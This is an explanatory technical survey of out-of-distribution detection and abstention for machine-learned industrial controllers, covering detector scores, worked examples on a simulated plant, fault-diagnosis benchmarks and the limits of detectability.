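# Out-of-distribution detection and abstention in learned industrial controllers

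## How learned controllers work and what can change around them

Automatic controllers run most factories, power plants and cooling systems. Some now use machine learning, which means engineers train a program on records or simulations of the plant (the physical process under control, such as a chiller, a reactor or a mill) instead of writing all the rules by hand. Training covers a limited range of conditions. Outside that range, the program still produces an output in the usual format at every step, but the output may be wrong. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means noticing that the plant has left the range. The program can respond by abstaining, which means it withholds its answer or action and lets a simpler system or a person decide.

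### The control loop

A sensor measures a physical property of the plant, such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller. The controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, the value the operators want, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, carries out the command. The plant responds, the sensor measures the result, and the cycle repeats. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the loop this way in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Loops are often nested, with a supervisory controller choosing the setpoints and faster local controllers holding them. Cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

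In mathematical form, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the plant as

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)),

where x is the state of the plant at step k, u is the controller's input to it and w is a disturbance, such as the weather. The sensors deliver y(k) = h(x(k), v(k)), the state seen through measurement noise v. A policy is any rule that turns the state or the measurements, usually together with a setpoint, into the next u. Trouble can enter through any of these terms: a bad sensor alters h, worn equipment alters f, and an unusual summer alters w.

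### Three kinds of learned component

A classifier sorts readings or pictures into categories, such as "sound" and "defective" in product inspection, or a healthy state and a list of known faults in fault diagnosis. The last stage of a neural network classifier is usually the softmax, which turns each category's raw score o into a probability by dividing exp(o) by the sum of exp(o) over all categories. The probabilities of the listed categories therefore always add up to one. Li, Atoui and Li (2025) point out in *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* that such a network can only choose among states its designers defined in advance. It therefore labels a previously unrecorded fault as one of the known faults or as "healthy".

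A learned policy chooses the actions itself. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, analyse one that ran the heating network of a research factory, deciding every three minutes which gas-fired units to run and whether to charge or discharge a heat store. It was trained in a simulator by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards they bring. In simulation, the policy had a lower operating cost than the factory's rule-based controller, at 7.2 against 8.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. On the real plant it cost slightly more (8.6 against 8.3), and its shortfall from the target temperature was 3.5 kelvin against 1.1. The real trials lasted three days and started from different conditions, so the exact differences deserve little weight. Still, the policy lost its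 cost advantage even though the engineers had calibrated the simulator on measurements from the plant. Operation stayed stable throughout, so a policy can lose most of its value without an obvious failure.

In model predictive control (MPC), the learned part is a model of the plant, and an optimiser chooses the actions. At each step, the optimiser uses the model to predict the effects of various input sequences, picks the best sequence within the plant's limits, applies its first input and then starts again from the new measurement. *Integrating a one-dimensional convolutional neural network with nonlinear model predictive control* (2026) applies this method to slug flow, in which plugs of liquid and gas surge alternately through a pipe. The network summarises recent history as h and predicts the rate of change as f(h) + q(h)·u, where q(h) represents how strongly the plant responds to the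 input u. The controller brought the process from 0 to a setpoint of 0.5 in about 1,518 seconds without oscillating. Part of that smoothness comes from the optimiser's cost function, which penalises large and abrupt inputs, so a smooth response is rather weak evidence that the network models the plant accurately.

Engineers can check a learned model by comparing its predictions with what the sensors then measure. They can't do this with a policy from model-free reinforcement learning, which contains no explicit prediction of the next measurement. Schoellig and colleagues note that such a policy has no built-in guarantees of stability or safety and no explicit account of its errors. To detect that the policy is relying on plant behavior that has since changed, engineers will usually have to train a separate model.

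### Why a controller differs from an image classifier

A controller's output changes the plant, which supplies the controller's next input, whereas an image classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog doesn't affect which photograph it sees next. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) give this difference as the reason methods built for images don't carry over directly in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark for OOD detectors in reinforcement learning.

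As a result, errors can compound. Training makes a model accurate on the training data but does not guarantee accuracy elsewhere, so a controller may choose an action that looks good only because the model is wrong about it (Kang, 2022, *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*). Checking one step ahead does not fully solve this. Kang compares the problem to a drone flying straight towards a tree, where every next position is free of obstacles until the drone is too close to turn. Similarly, a plant can be in a familiar state from which every available action eventually leads to an unfamiliar one.

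Small errors also move the plant, even when they don't compound. Lippi (2026) calculates how far in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*. In the one-dimensional case, the network's error adds a constant push p at every step, and the loop shrinks any deviation x to a fraction φ of its size per step. The deviation settles where x = φx + p, so x = p/(1 − φ). It is ten times the push when φ = 0.9 and less than twice the push when φ = 0.4. The analysis holds near an equilibrium and assumes that a conventional controller keeps the loop stable. Within those limits, putting a trained network in charge shifts the data away from what the network learned on, before any part of the plant has worn out.

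Feedback affects the training data too. Many plants cannot safely run without control, so an older controller has to stay active while engineers record data. Its actions respond to the same disturbances that affect the plant, and Lippi notes that a network fitted to such records partly learns the disturbances in place of the plant's response. A controller that rarely varies its actions causes a different problem. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues trained networks on records from a rule-based chiller controller, and the networks often ignored the actions and predicted from the state alone. Their prediction error was still low because the recorded actions hardly varied. Better control makes this problem worse, because data from a steadier plant contain less information about how it responds.

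### Alarms, abstention and fallback

A detector scores how unusual the data are at each moment of operation and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The alarm may lead to abstention. A classifier can abstain by answering "unknown" and calling an inspector, but a controller needs a fallback because the valve must always be in some position. The fallback may be a simpler controller, a safe state or a human operator. In the heating network that Lademann and colleagues describe, the automation system restores rule-based control whenever the buffer tank leaves its permitted temperature band (45 to 85 °C in production mode) and lets the policy resume once the temperature is back inside. Because this trigger is a physical limit, it responds to a shift only once the consequences have become large.

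The false alarm rate is the share of checks during normal operation that raise an alarm. A detector that runs every five minutes makes 288 checks a day, so a rate of 1% means about three false alarms daily. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025), guidance from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners, warns that erroneous alarms distract operators and can cause needless downtime. Detection delay is the time from the start of a shift to the first alarm.

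Researchers most often compare detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a random abnormal case a higher score than a random normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare, but it poorly predicts how an alarm will perform, because an alarm needs a threshold. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, one detector reached an AUROC of 0.927 on a fault that changed the system's dynamics. Mittag and colleagues had set its threshold at the highest score in a held-out set of normal data, so the alarm came on average 297 steps after the fault began, out of 334 remaining (runs with no alarm count as 334). On a stuck actuator, the best detector reached 0.919, but a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the faulty steps also flagged 51% of the normal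 ones.

### Four places where a change can show

A distribution shift is any difference between training conditions and operating conditions. Sorting shifts by where the evidence appears is useful because the location of the evidence determines which detectors could work.

Some shifts can be detected from a single observation. In the buildings where they worked, Luo and colleagues found sensors reporting physically implausible values, and one such reading is enough to raise an alarm. They also found sensors stuck at one value. If that value is plausible, detecting the fault requires several readings or a second sensor.

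Other shifts show only in the relationship between action and response. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) lists a sticking condenser cooling-water valve among the faults in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant used as a standard test for fault diagnosis. The controller commands more water, but the valve doesn't move. The command and, at first, the temperature that follows are each ordinary, so the fault shows only when they are considered together.

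According to Luo and colleagues, chillers lose capacity and performance over months to years through fouling, the buildup of mineral scale, biofilm, dirt and corrosion on the heat exchangers. The change is too slow to see from one five-minute step to the next. Cleaning restores efficiency at once, so conditions shift abruptly for a model that has slowly adapted to the dirty exchanger.

The last group of changes has no visible effect under current operation. Large chiller plants, for example, have several pumps, partly for redundancy. If a standby pump without its own monitor seizes while the others carry the load, every reading, command and response stays the same. Such a change is dormant, meaning that it goes unnoticed until the pump is needed.

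Where a fault shows up depends on the instruments and the policy as well as on the fault itself. A position sensor on the sticking valve would directly show the gap between commanded and actual opening, and a policy that regularly switched between pumps would soon try to use the seized one.

*OOD-RL-Bench* gives some idea of how difficulty rises along this list. Mittag and colleagues trained a policy to land a simulated spacecraft, introduced nine kinds of fault and ran eight detectors on each. The table matches their faults to the industrial examples and gives the best detector's AUROC.

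| Where the change shows | Industrial example | Nearest benchmark fault | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a single observation | Implausible sensor reading | Sensor noise; sensor dropout | 0.999; 0.998 |
| In the link between action and response | Sticking valve | Stuck actuator; altered dynamics; dynamics altered under one action only | 0.919; 0.927; 0.636 |
| Only over time | Fouled heat exchanger | Gradual drift in dynamics | 0.869 |
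| Nowhere under present operation | Failed standby pump | None | (0.5 in principle) |

The standby pump example doesn't need an experiment to support it, because a detector that only observes the plant can't do better than chance when the healthy and faulty plants produce the same data.

The ordering is a rule of thumb. Dynamics that changed under only one of the four actions were harder to detect than gradual drift, though the benchmark's drift reached full strength in 200 steps, far faster than any fouling. The best detector scored only 0.697 on delayed sensor readings, because each reading was plausible. The size of a change matters as much as its kind. The best detector for altered dynamics scored 0.927 when the fault multiplied each change of state by 2.2, but 0.608 when the factor was 1.15. These results also come from one simulated lander, so they are a poor guide to the exact figures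 to expect in a chemical works. The broad progression is still sound, because each step down the list removes evidence that the detectors above it rely on. The following sections keep this order, from single strange observations to changes that leave no trace in normal data.

### A running example

A small constructed plant will serve for the calculations. Let x(t) be the deviation of a temperature from its setpoint, in degrees, and u(t) the control input, with one step every five minutes:

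x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + noise, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5.

The noise is random, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The value of a means that without control a deviation keeps 90% of its size from one step to the next. The value of b means that one unit of input moves the next temperature by half a degree. The policy is the simplest possible feedback, u(t) = −x(t): when the plant is one degree too warm, apply one unit of cooling. Substituting it gives

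x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) − 0.5·x(t) + noise = 0.4·x(t) + noise.

Without noise, the controller would multiply each deviation by 0.4 at every step. A deviation of 1 degree would fall to 0.4 degrees after five minutes, 0.16 after ten and 0.064 after fifteen, compared with 0.73 degrees after fifteen minutes without control. Noise keeps the temperature from settling completely. In steady operation, the variance V of x satisfies V = 0.4²·V + 0.1², so the standard deviation is about 0.11 degrees.

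## Recognising an unfamiliar observation

The simplest detectors score each observation on its own. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026), which concerns a gas-sensor array for crop diseases, gives the usual rule for a classifier, which answers "unknown" if the score s(x) exceeds a threshold τ and otherwise names the most probable class. Engineers can apply the same scores to a short window of operation by stacking the last few readings into one vector.

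### Five kinds of score

The score that needs the least computation is a classifier's own confidence, max p(k|x), the largest of the softmax probabilities it already computes. However, this score measures doubt about which known class fits, and a reading may fit none of them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a cat-or-dog classifier that confidently labels an aeroplane because the aeroplane shares a feature that separates cats from dogs. They tested 14 image classifiers with scores of this type. At thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the classifiers also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Familiar photographs showing several objects got low confidence, and the scores barely separated them from unfamiliar images (AUROC about 0.6).

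Mahalanobis distance ignores the classes and measures how far a reading lies from the average, allowing for the way sensors vary together:

d²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Here μ is the average normal reading and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each sensor varies and how closely each pair moves together. With n sensors, computing a score takes roughly n² multiplications, which is trivial for most plants.

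Suppose a chilled-water pipe has two thermometers. The first averages 7.0 °C and the second, further along, 7.2 °C. Each has a standard deviation of 0.4 °C, and their correlation ρ is 0.9. They now read 7.6 and 6.6 °C. Each is 1.5 standard deviations from its average, which is quite ordinary. With z₁ and z₂ for the deviations in standard deviations, the formula becomes

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²) = (2.25 + 4.05 + 2.25) / 0.19 = 45.

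If both thermometers had read 1.5 standard deviations high, the middle term would have been negative and d² only 2.4. With Gaussian data, about 30% of normal readings have a d² above 2.4, and fewer than one in a billion have a d² above 45. The observed reading is so unusual because the water normally warms by 0.2 degrees between the thermometers, and here it appears to have cooled by one degree.

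The formula treats normal data as a single elliptical cloud. A plant with two operating modes has two clouds, and the formula gives a perfect score to the average between them, even though the plant may never operate there. Irrelevant sensors also weaken detection. When the threshold is set to flag 1% of normal readings, the two-thermometer detector always catches the pair above, but it catches the pair only about 68% of the time with 98 healthy, unrelated sensors added, and 8% of the time with 998 added. Li, Lu and colleagues found the same problem in image networks. Keeping only the most relevant features raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best selection for one kind of foreign image made detection of other kinds worse.

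Density estimates can handle several clouds. Kernel density estimation puts a small bump K of width h on each of the N training readings and averages them:

p̂(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ K_h(x − xᵢ), with score −log p̂(x).

A simple version has to compare every new reading with all N stored ones. Mittag and colleagues note that it performs worse when the data has many dimensions or the width is badly chosen. Normalizing flows, neural networks that compute a density directly, don't require stored readings but must be trained.

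Density models can also assign high densities to unfamiliar observations. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to those in CIFAR-10, as *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) recounts. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain that a region can have a high density but be so small that it contains almost no probability. For example, in a plant with 100 independent sensors with Gaussian noise, normal readings have a d² of around 100, and only about 1% fall below 70. A logging fault that replaced every value with its long-term average would give d² = 0 and the highest possible density, although the real plant would practically never produce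 such a reading.

Kamkari and colleagues' remedy is to estimate, alongside the density, how many directions the data can vary in near the point. They matched or beat the best published results for the same kinds of model. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, instead disturbs each input more strongly the less it resembles stored normal examples. This restored the expected ordering, even when the flow received only meaningless noise instead of the input, which suggests that the improvement comes mostly from the comparison with stored examples. Li, Lu and colleagues doubt that better density models will solve the problem. When they deliberately made a Gaussian model of image features less accurate, detection improved. The useful quantity is the ratio p(x|foreign)/p(x), and normal data can be used to estimate only the denominator.

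An autoencoder is a network that compresses a reading with an encoder f and restores it with a decoder g. Its score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − g(f(x))‖², which requires training a network and running it once per reading. A linear autoencoder that compressed the two thermometer readings to one number would keep their shared level. It would restore 7.6 and 6.6 °C as 7.0 and 7.2 °C, an error 45 times the average for normal readings. But it would restore 27.0 and 27.2 °C perfectly, although the water is 20 degrees too warm and d² is about 2,600.

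*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that linear autoencoders can reconstruct points far from their training data with low error, and shows similar failures in nonlinear ones. Bouman and Heskes trained a nonlinear autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, then constructed an image that resembled none of these digits. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed training image. Whether such failures appeared depended on the random starting weights and the length of training, so passing a test on a few known faults is weak evidence that a detector is reliable. Bouman and Heskes advise users to search for points with low error far from the training data before relying on the detector.

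The last family trains M models on different random resamples of the data and scores their disagreement:

s(x) = (1/M) Σₘ ‖ŷₘ(x) − ȳ(x)‖²,

where ŷₘ is one model's prediction and ȳ the average. Training and running cost about M times as much as for one model. The idea is that data force the models to agree where there are many examples and leave them free to differ elsewhere. In a classifier, this also separates two kinds of doubt. If two models both give a fault a probability of one half, the reading is ambiguous but they don't disagree. If one gives 1 and the other 0, the average is still one half, but all the uncertainty comes from disagreement.

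Disagreement between the models shrinks as training data accumulate, even at points the data don't cover. In the running example, let each model be a straight line that predicts the next temperature deviation from the present one. Deviations in normal records rarely exceed half a degree. At a deviation of 5 degrees, the lines typically differ by about 4.6/√N degrees, where N is the number of training records. That is 0.46 degrees for 100 records and 0.046 for 10,000. If the cooling valve is already fully open at 5 degrees, all the models will be wrong, but they will differ by less than the plant's noise. Li, Lu and colleagues saw the same effect in an image classifier, where adding more data of the familiar kind made detection based on disagreement worse.

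### Switching controllers in a particle accelerator

*Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) uses one of these scores to choose between two controllers for a simulated section of a linear accelerator, where 22 magnets focus the beam. A reinforcement-learning policy sets all the magnet strengths quickly. The fallback is extremum seeking, a slower method that varies the settings and follows measured improvements in beam quality.

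Each observation describes the width of the beam and its slope, horizontally and vertically, at 4,000 points, which makes 16,000 numbers. Saxena and Scheinker generated 700,000 normal profiles by randomly varying the magnet strengths around an expert's setting, and trained a variational autoencoder on 680,000 of them. This kind of autoencoder encodes each input as a small probability distribution, and its training pushes the encoded data towards a standard Gaussian. The compressed, or latent, version of a profile has three numbers, so the Mahalanobis formula reduces to

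d² = z₁² + z₂² + z₃².

If d² is at most τ, the policy acts. Above τ, extremum seeking takes over, starting from the policy's recommended setting.

The magnets had fixed positions during training. For the test, Saxena and Scheinker moved one magnet by up to a metre along the beamline, which made the beam profile jagged, with large excursions. They compared 128 of these altered profiles with 8,192 normal test profiles. In a plot of the latent space, the altered profiles trail away from the normal ones as the magnet moves, and both the distance and the reconstruction error increase. The autoencoder had no information about the magnet's position, so these increases reflect changes in the beam profile alone.

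That plot is the only evidence for detection. Values on its colour scale rise from roughly 2–4 in the normal cloud to 5–6 for the largest movements. Saxena and Scheinker report error statistics only for normal profiles, which three latent numbers reproduced better than two. They give no detection rate, false alarm rate or value for τ, and leave tests of the complete switching controller to future work.

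It is also hard to tell how good the separation is, because the plotted values are described as distances but the switch uses squared distances. In a three-dimensional standard Gaussian, squared distances average 3, which would fit a normal range of 2–4. If the plotted values are squared distances, about 17% of normal profiles would exceed 5, and a switch set at 5 would often remove a policy that was working well. If they are plain distances, only about one normal profile in 65,000 would exceed 5. Both figures assume that the latent data are Gaussian.

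Another problem is that the detector and the policy learned from different data. The policy trained on several beamline configurations, while the detector's autoencoder trained on variations around one expert setting. A profile could therefore resemble the policy's training data but not the detector's, or the reverse.

### Faults missing from the catalogue

Open-set fault diagnosis identifies known faults and rejects unknown ones. Li, Atoui and Li's method is designed for plants with several operating modes. A network first extracts features from a window of readings. A clustering algorithm then divides each health state into as many groups as there are modes, because the same fault can look different in different modes. For a new case, the method finds the nearest group within the predicted state and computes the Mahalanobis distance to its centre. A Weibull curve, fitted to the largest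 distances among correctly classified training cases, converts this distance into a probability of rejection.

They compared it with six other methods on two simulated processes and a real test rig with blocked pumps and pipes. The table gives average accuracy, which counts both correct diagnoses and correct rejections.

| Method | Tennessee Eastman | Stirred-tank reactor | Test rig |
|---|---|---|---|
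| Softmax confidence | 82.9% | 57.7% | 22.8% |
| OpenMax (distance from class averages) | 73.2% | 70.7% | 47.8% |
| ViM (features combined with raw class scores) | 73.9% | 65.2% | 99.5% |
| Li, Atoui and Li's method | 98.0% | 98.2% | 99.7% |

Accuracy makes the older methods look better than they are. On Tennessee Eastman, they wrongly rejected under 2% of known conditions on average, but accepted more than half of the unknown faults as known. The new method accepted 1.28% of them. On one of the rig's two tasks, four methods all had 28.97% accuracy, as expected if they had accepted every unknown case.

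Li, Atoui and Li's 98% on Tennessee Eastman comes from a selection of faults that omits 3, 9 and 15. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) reports that most studies leave out these three, which researchers widely regard as undetectable. With all 20 standard faults included, that paper's graph network reached a mean AUROC of 0.77 at telling faulty from normal operation. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ, but 0.77 is probably the better guide to how a detector will perform on faults that nobody has selected for it.

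Operating modes also cause problems for autoencoders. Islam and Carden (2026), in *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems*, compared one autoencoder trained on three product grades of the Tennessee Eastman process with a separate autoencoder for each grade. They then changed the grade without updating the monitor. In the worst case, the shared model detected the change in only two of nine runs, while the separate models detected it in all nine. The shared model had been trained on the new grade, so the data resembled its training data, and it had no information about which product the plant was supposed to be making. Separate models need that information at every step, and their advantage on ordinary faults was small (AUROC 0.72 against 0.68).

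A new fault can also lie between two known ones. For bearing faults, *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) combines two tests. One rejects a case that lies more than three standard deviations from the nearest class centre. The other rejects a case if its distance to the nearest centre is more than 0.3 times its distance to the second-nearest, since such a case does not clearly belong to either class.

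An alternative is to train the classifier with an extra "other" class. Li, Lu and colleagues tried this with a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the "other" examples. It recognised bottles and cans as foreign but struggled with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. An "other fault" class will likewise help mainly with faults similar to those the engineers thought to include.

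Testing has the same limitation, because the "unknown" fault is always one that somebody has recorded. In *Adaptive Unknown Fault Detection and Few-Shot Continual Learning for Condition Monitoring* (2026), the fault was a damaged tool in ultrasonic metal welding, and the detector flagged it consistently. This result is useful evidence that the detector can flag damaged tools, but it is weaker evidence that it would flag a fault nobody has seen.

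### When detection is possible at all

Some failures occur whichever score is used. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that an algorithm trained only on normal data can't approach the best achievable performance for every kind of foreign data if normal and foreign data may overlap. A single reading from a sensor stuck at a plausible value is an example of such overlap.

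Fang and colleagues show that even when overlap is ruled out, detection with standard fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible readings is finite. Digital sensors technically meet this condition, but ten sensors with 4,096 levels each have about 10³⁶ possible combinations, so the exception is of little practical use. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

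Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that real data often have helpful structure. Suppose every foreign reading is more than a distance τ from every possible normal reading. Then anything within τ of a training example must be normal, and a detector can accept it and reject the rest. As examples accumulate, they cover the normal region and false alarms become rare. If the region also has a known maximum size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples they need. A sufficiently smooth probability density can replace the assumption of a gap between normal and foreign readings.

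The reply is convincing for some faults. When a broken sensor drops to zero, there is a clear gap between its readings and normal ones. Fouling leaves no such gap, because the plant moves continuously from clean to dirty. Coverage is also hard to achieve, because dividing the ranges of ten sensors into ten parts each gives ten billion cells. Normal operation fills only a small fraction of these cells, but an engineer has to know or assume which ones.

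### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

An abstaining system should withhold wrong outputs, but an unfamiliar input is only indirect evidence that the output is wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct. The scope can include inputs outside the training data's range and exclude some within it. When they brightened test images by a factor of two, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A perfect detector of brightened images would have rejected the 80% that the classifier got right and accepted the 6% of original images that it got wrong. Guérin and colleagues also ran six detectors in 54 test settings and found that ranking them by OOD detection did not identify the best detector of errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*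 (2026) cites later studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection generally did worse at finding a model's mistakes.

The objection is weaker for unknown faults because a classifier can't correctly name a fault missing from its list, so it gets every unknown fault wrong, as Guérin and colleagues acknowledge. The objection matters more when conditions change but a correct answer still exists, as in an unusually hot summer. Li, Lu and colleagues say engineers would often prefer a model that handles mild changes to one that only flags them, and the two aims can conflict. When they trained an image classifier to give low-confidence predictions on outliers, its accuracy on altered but recognisable images fell by over 10%.

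Measuring errors directly would be better, but it requires correct answers to compare with. Unlike a labelled image dataset, plant data has no label for the best valve position, least of all in conditions where the plant has never operated. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends complementary monitors and demonstrates them on runway detection for landing aircraft. One checks the operating limits that engineers specified, another detects unfamiliar inputs within those limits, and a third checks the model's outputs or internal activity for signs of error. For a chiller, the specified limits might cover outdoor temperature and cooling load, which are simple to check and easy for operators to understand.

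The worst case for a controller is a plant that has changed while its readings still look familiar. Suppose the actuator in the running example loses half its strength, so that b falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The loop now shrinks each deviation to 65% of its size per step instead of 40%, and the standard deviation of the temperature rises from 0.11 to 0.13 degrees. A threshold that flagged 1% of readings before the fault would flag about 3.3% afterwards. Nearly every temperature still looks normal, and the smaller temperature change after each command is a clearer sign of the fault.

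## Recognising changed dynamics from actions and responses

A transition model predicts the next observation from the current observation and the action. The residual, the difference between that prediction and the measurement, can reveal a change in the plant even when every reading looks normal. In the running example, a model fitted to the healthy plant predicts 0.9·x + 0.5·u. Suppose an operator moves the setpoint by 2 degrees, so that x = 2 and the policy applies u = −2. The model predicts a deviation of 0.8 degrees five minutes later. If the actuator has lost half its strength (b = 0.25), the deviation will be about 1.3 degrees. That reading looks normal because the deviation passes through 1.3 degrees after every such setpoint change, but the residual of 0.5 degrees is five times the standard deviation of the noise.

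The same fault is much harder to see while the plant is steady, because its effect on the residual is a quarter of the input and the inputs are small. Near the setpoint, a threshold that flagged 1% of residuals before the fault would flag 1.4% afterwards. A threshold on the temperature itself would flag 3.3%, because the temperature accumulates the effects of many weak responses, while each residual contains only one. A better clue is that the residuals are correlated with the inputs. A line fitted to 100 residuals against the inputs that preceded them (a little over eight hours of data) would have a slope of −0.25, with a standard error of about 0.08. For a healthy plant, the slope would be near zero.

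### An ensemble of predictions

*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) defined the task as detecting that a process's dynamics differ from those in training. Its main detector monitored the errors of a recurrent network that predicted future observations from past ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), a detector that also used the action to make its predictions. PEDM has since become the usual baseline.

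To build it, engineers first run the finished policy under normal conditions and record every transition (s, a, s′), where s is the observation, a the action and s′ the next observation. They set some of the data aside for validation and train five networks on the rest, each with different starting weights and its own random resample. Each network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every component of s′. Training minimises

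½ log σ² + (s′ − μ)² / (2σ²).

The second term penalises errors, most heavily where the predicted variance is small. The first term prevents the network from reducing that penalty by predicting a large variance everywhere.

In operation, PEDM draws 200 possible next observations from each of its five networks. When the real observation arrives, it computes the squared error of all 1,000 draws, combines the errors into one score, and compares the score with a threshold set on the validation data. The ensemble disagreement of the previous section compares the models with each other but never with the measurement, so it can miss a change in how a valve behaves if all the models agree on the old behaviour.

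The detector's sensitivity depends on how the errors are combined. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues use the smallest error, so the score is low if any draw came close. In the running example, the most extreme of 1,000 draws typically lies about 3.2 standard deviations from the mean, so any residual below about 0.3 degrees scores close to zero. With the weakened actuator, a one-degree disturbance would produce a residual of about 0.25 degrees, which PEDM would probably miss, but it would register the two-degree setpoint change.

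Haider and colleagues don't expect an alarm for every change. They call a change minor if the policy should perform as well as before, and severe if its performance should suffer. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues tested PEDM on both kinds in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). On CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole, PEDM's AUROC was 0.59–0.82 for minor changes and 0.90–1.00 for severe ones. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, it was 0.59–0.74 for minor changes and at least 0.95 for four of the five severe ones. For the fifth, a change in the arm's mass, it was 0.56.

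Ignoring minor changes is reasonable for a robot that only has to finish its task, but less acceptable in a plant, where a minor change may be the first stage of wear that the maintenance team would want to know about.

### Nine faults on a simulated lander

The main benchmarks for these detectors use simulated games and robots, not process plants. *OOD-RL-Bench*, published in July 2026, takes its lander from the game LunarLander. The lander's policy receives eight numbers (position, velocity, tilt, rate of turn and whether each leg touches the ground) and selects one of four engine commands. Mittag and colleagues fitted their eight detectors to 30 normal flights, then scored 20 flights with each of the nine faults. Flights lasted up to 500 steps, and the fault began a third of the way through.

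PEDM had the highest average AUROC, at 0.874. A detector that computes simple statistics over a sliding window of readings came second, at 0.839. It was best at detecting sensor noise (0.999), which is visible in the readings alone. A density estimate did best on the stuck actuator (0.919). The logged commands didn't show this fault because they came from the policy, not the engines, but the fault soon pushed the lander into unusual positions.

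PEDM ranked first on the other transition faults: dynamics scaled by a constant factor (0.927), gradual drift (0.869), delayed observations (0.697) and dynamics altered under one action only (0.636). A delayed observation is up to ten steps old, so the prediction error is only as large as the lander's movement over those steps. The error would be even smaller in a plant that changes slowly.

The low AUROC for the last fault may be partly due to labelling. The fault acted only when the main engine fired, but the benchmark labels every step after the onset as faulty. If the engine fired on 27% of steps, a detector that recognised every affected step and guessed on the rest would have an AUROC of about 0.64. However, PEDM also raised no alarms in the 20 flights with this fault, so labelling doesn't fully explain the low score.

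PEDM's alarms were late on other faults too. In the first section, it ranked scaled dynamics well but needed an average of 297 of the remaining 334 steps to raise an alarm. The sliding-window detector had almost the same AUROC on that fault (0.899) and raised its alarm after 27 steps. Most of the difference probably comes from the thresholds, because PEDM used the maximum of the normal scores and most of the other detectors used a high percentile. Nasvytis and colleagues used a different alarm rule, CUSUM, which adds up evidence over time, and PEDM was still late. For a severe external force on the robot arm, its AUROC was 0.98, but the alarm took about 200 steps, as long as for the minor version.

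### Comparing scores at the same moment

These AUROCs are lower than a simpler evaluation would have produced. A model may predict free fall better than the moment a leg touches the ground, so scores often rise during a normal flight. Comparing the scores after a fault with those before it counts this rise as successful detection.

Mittag and colleagues measured how much credit detectors get for drift alone by labelling the last two-thirds of fault-free flights as "faulty". A detector whose output does not drift during a flight should score about 0.5. PEDM and four others scored between 0.64 and 0.68, and Lyapunov divergence, which is based on how quickly neighbouring trajectories separate, scored 0.812.

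Matched-time evaluation removes the credit a detector gets when its score merely changes as a flight goes on. For every faulty flight, the evaluator also simulates a fault-free twin with the same random seed, and compares the score at step 300 of one with the score at step 300 of the other. The average AUROC of Lyapunov divergence then fell from 0.901 to 0.539, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, while PEDM's fell from 0.935 to 0.874. A follow-up paper, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), repeated the fault-free test on fifteen detectors, and eight of them appeared to detect the imaginary fault.

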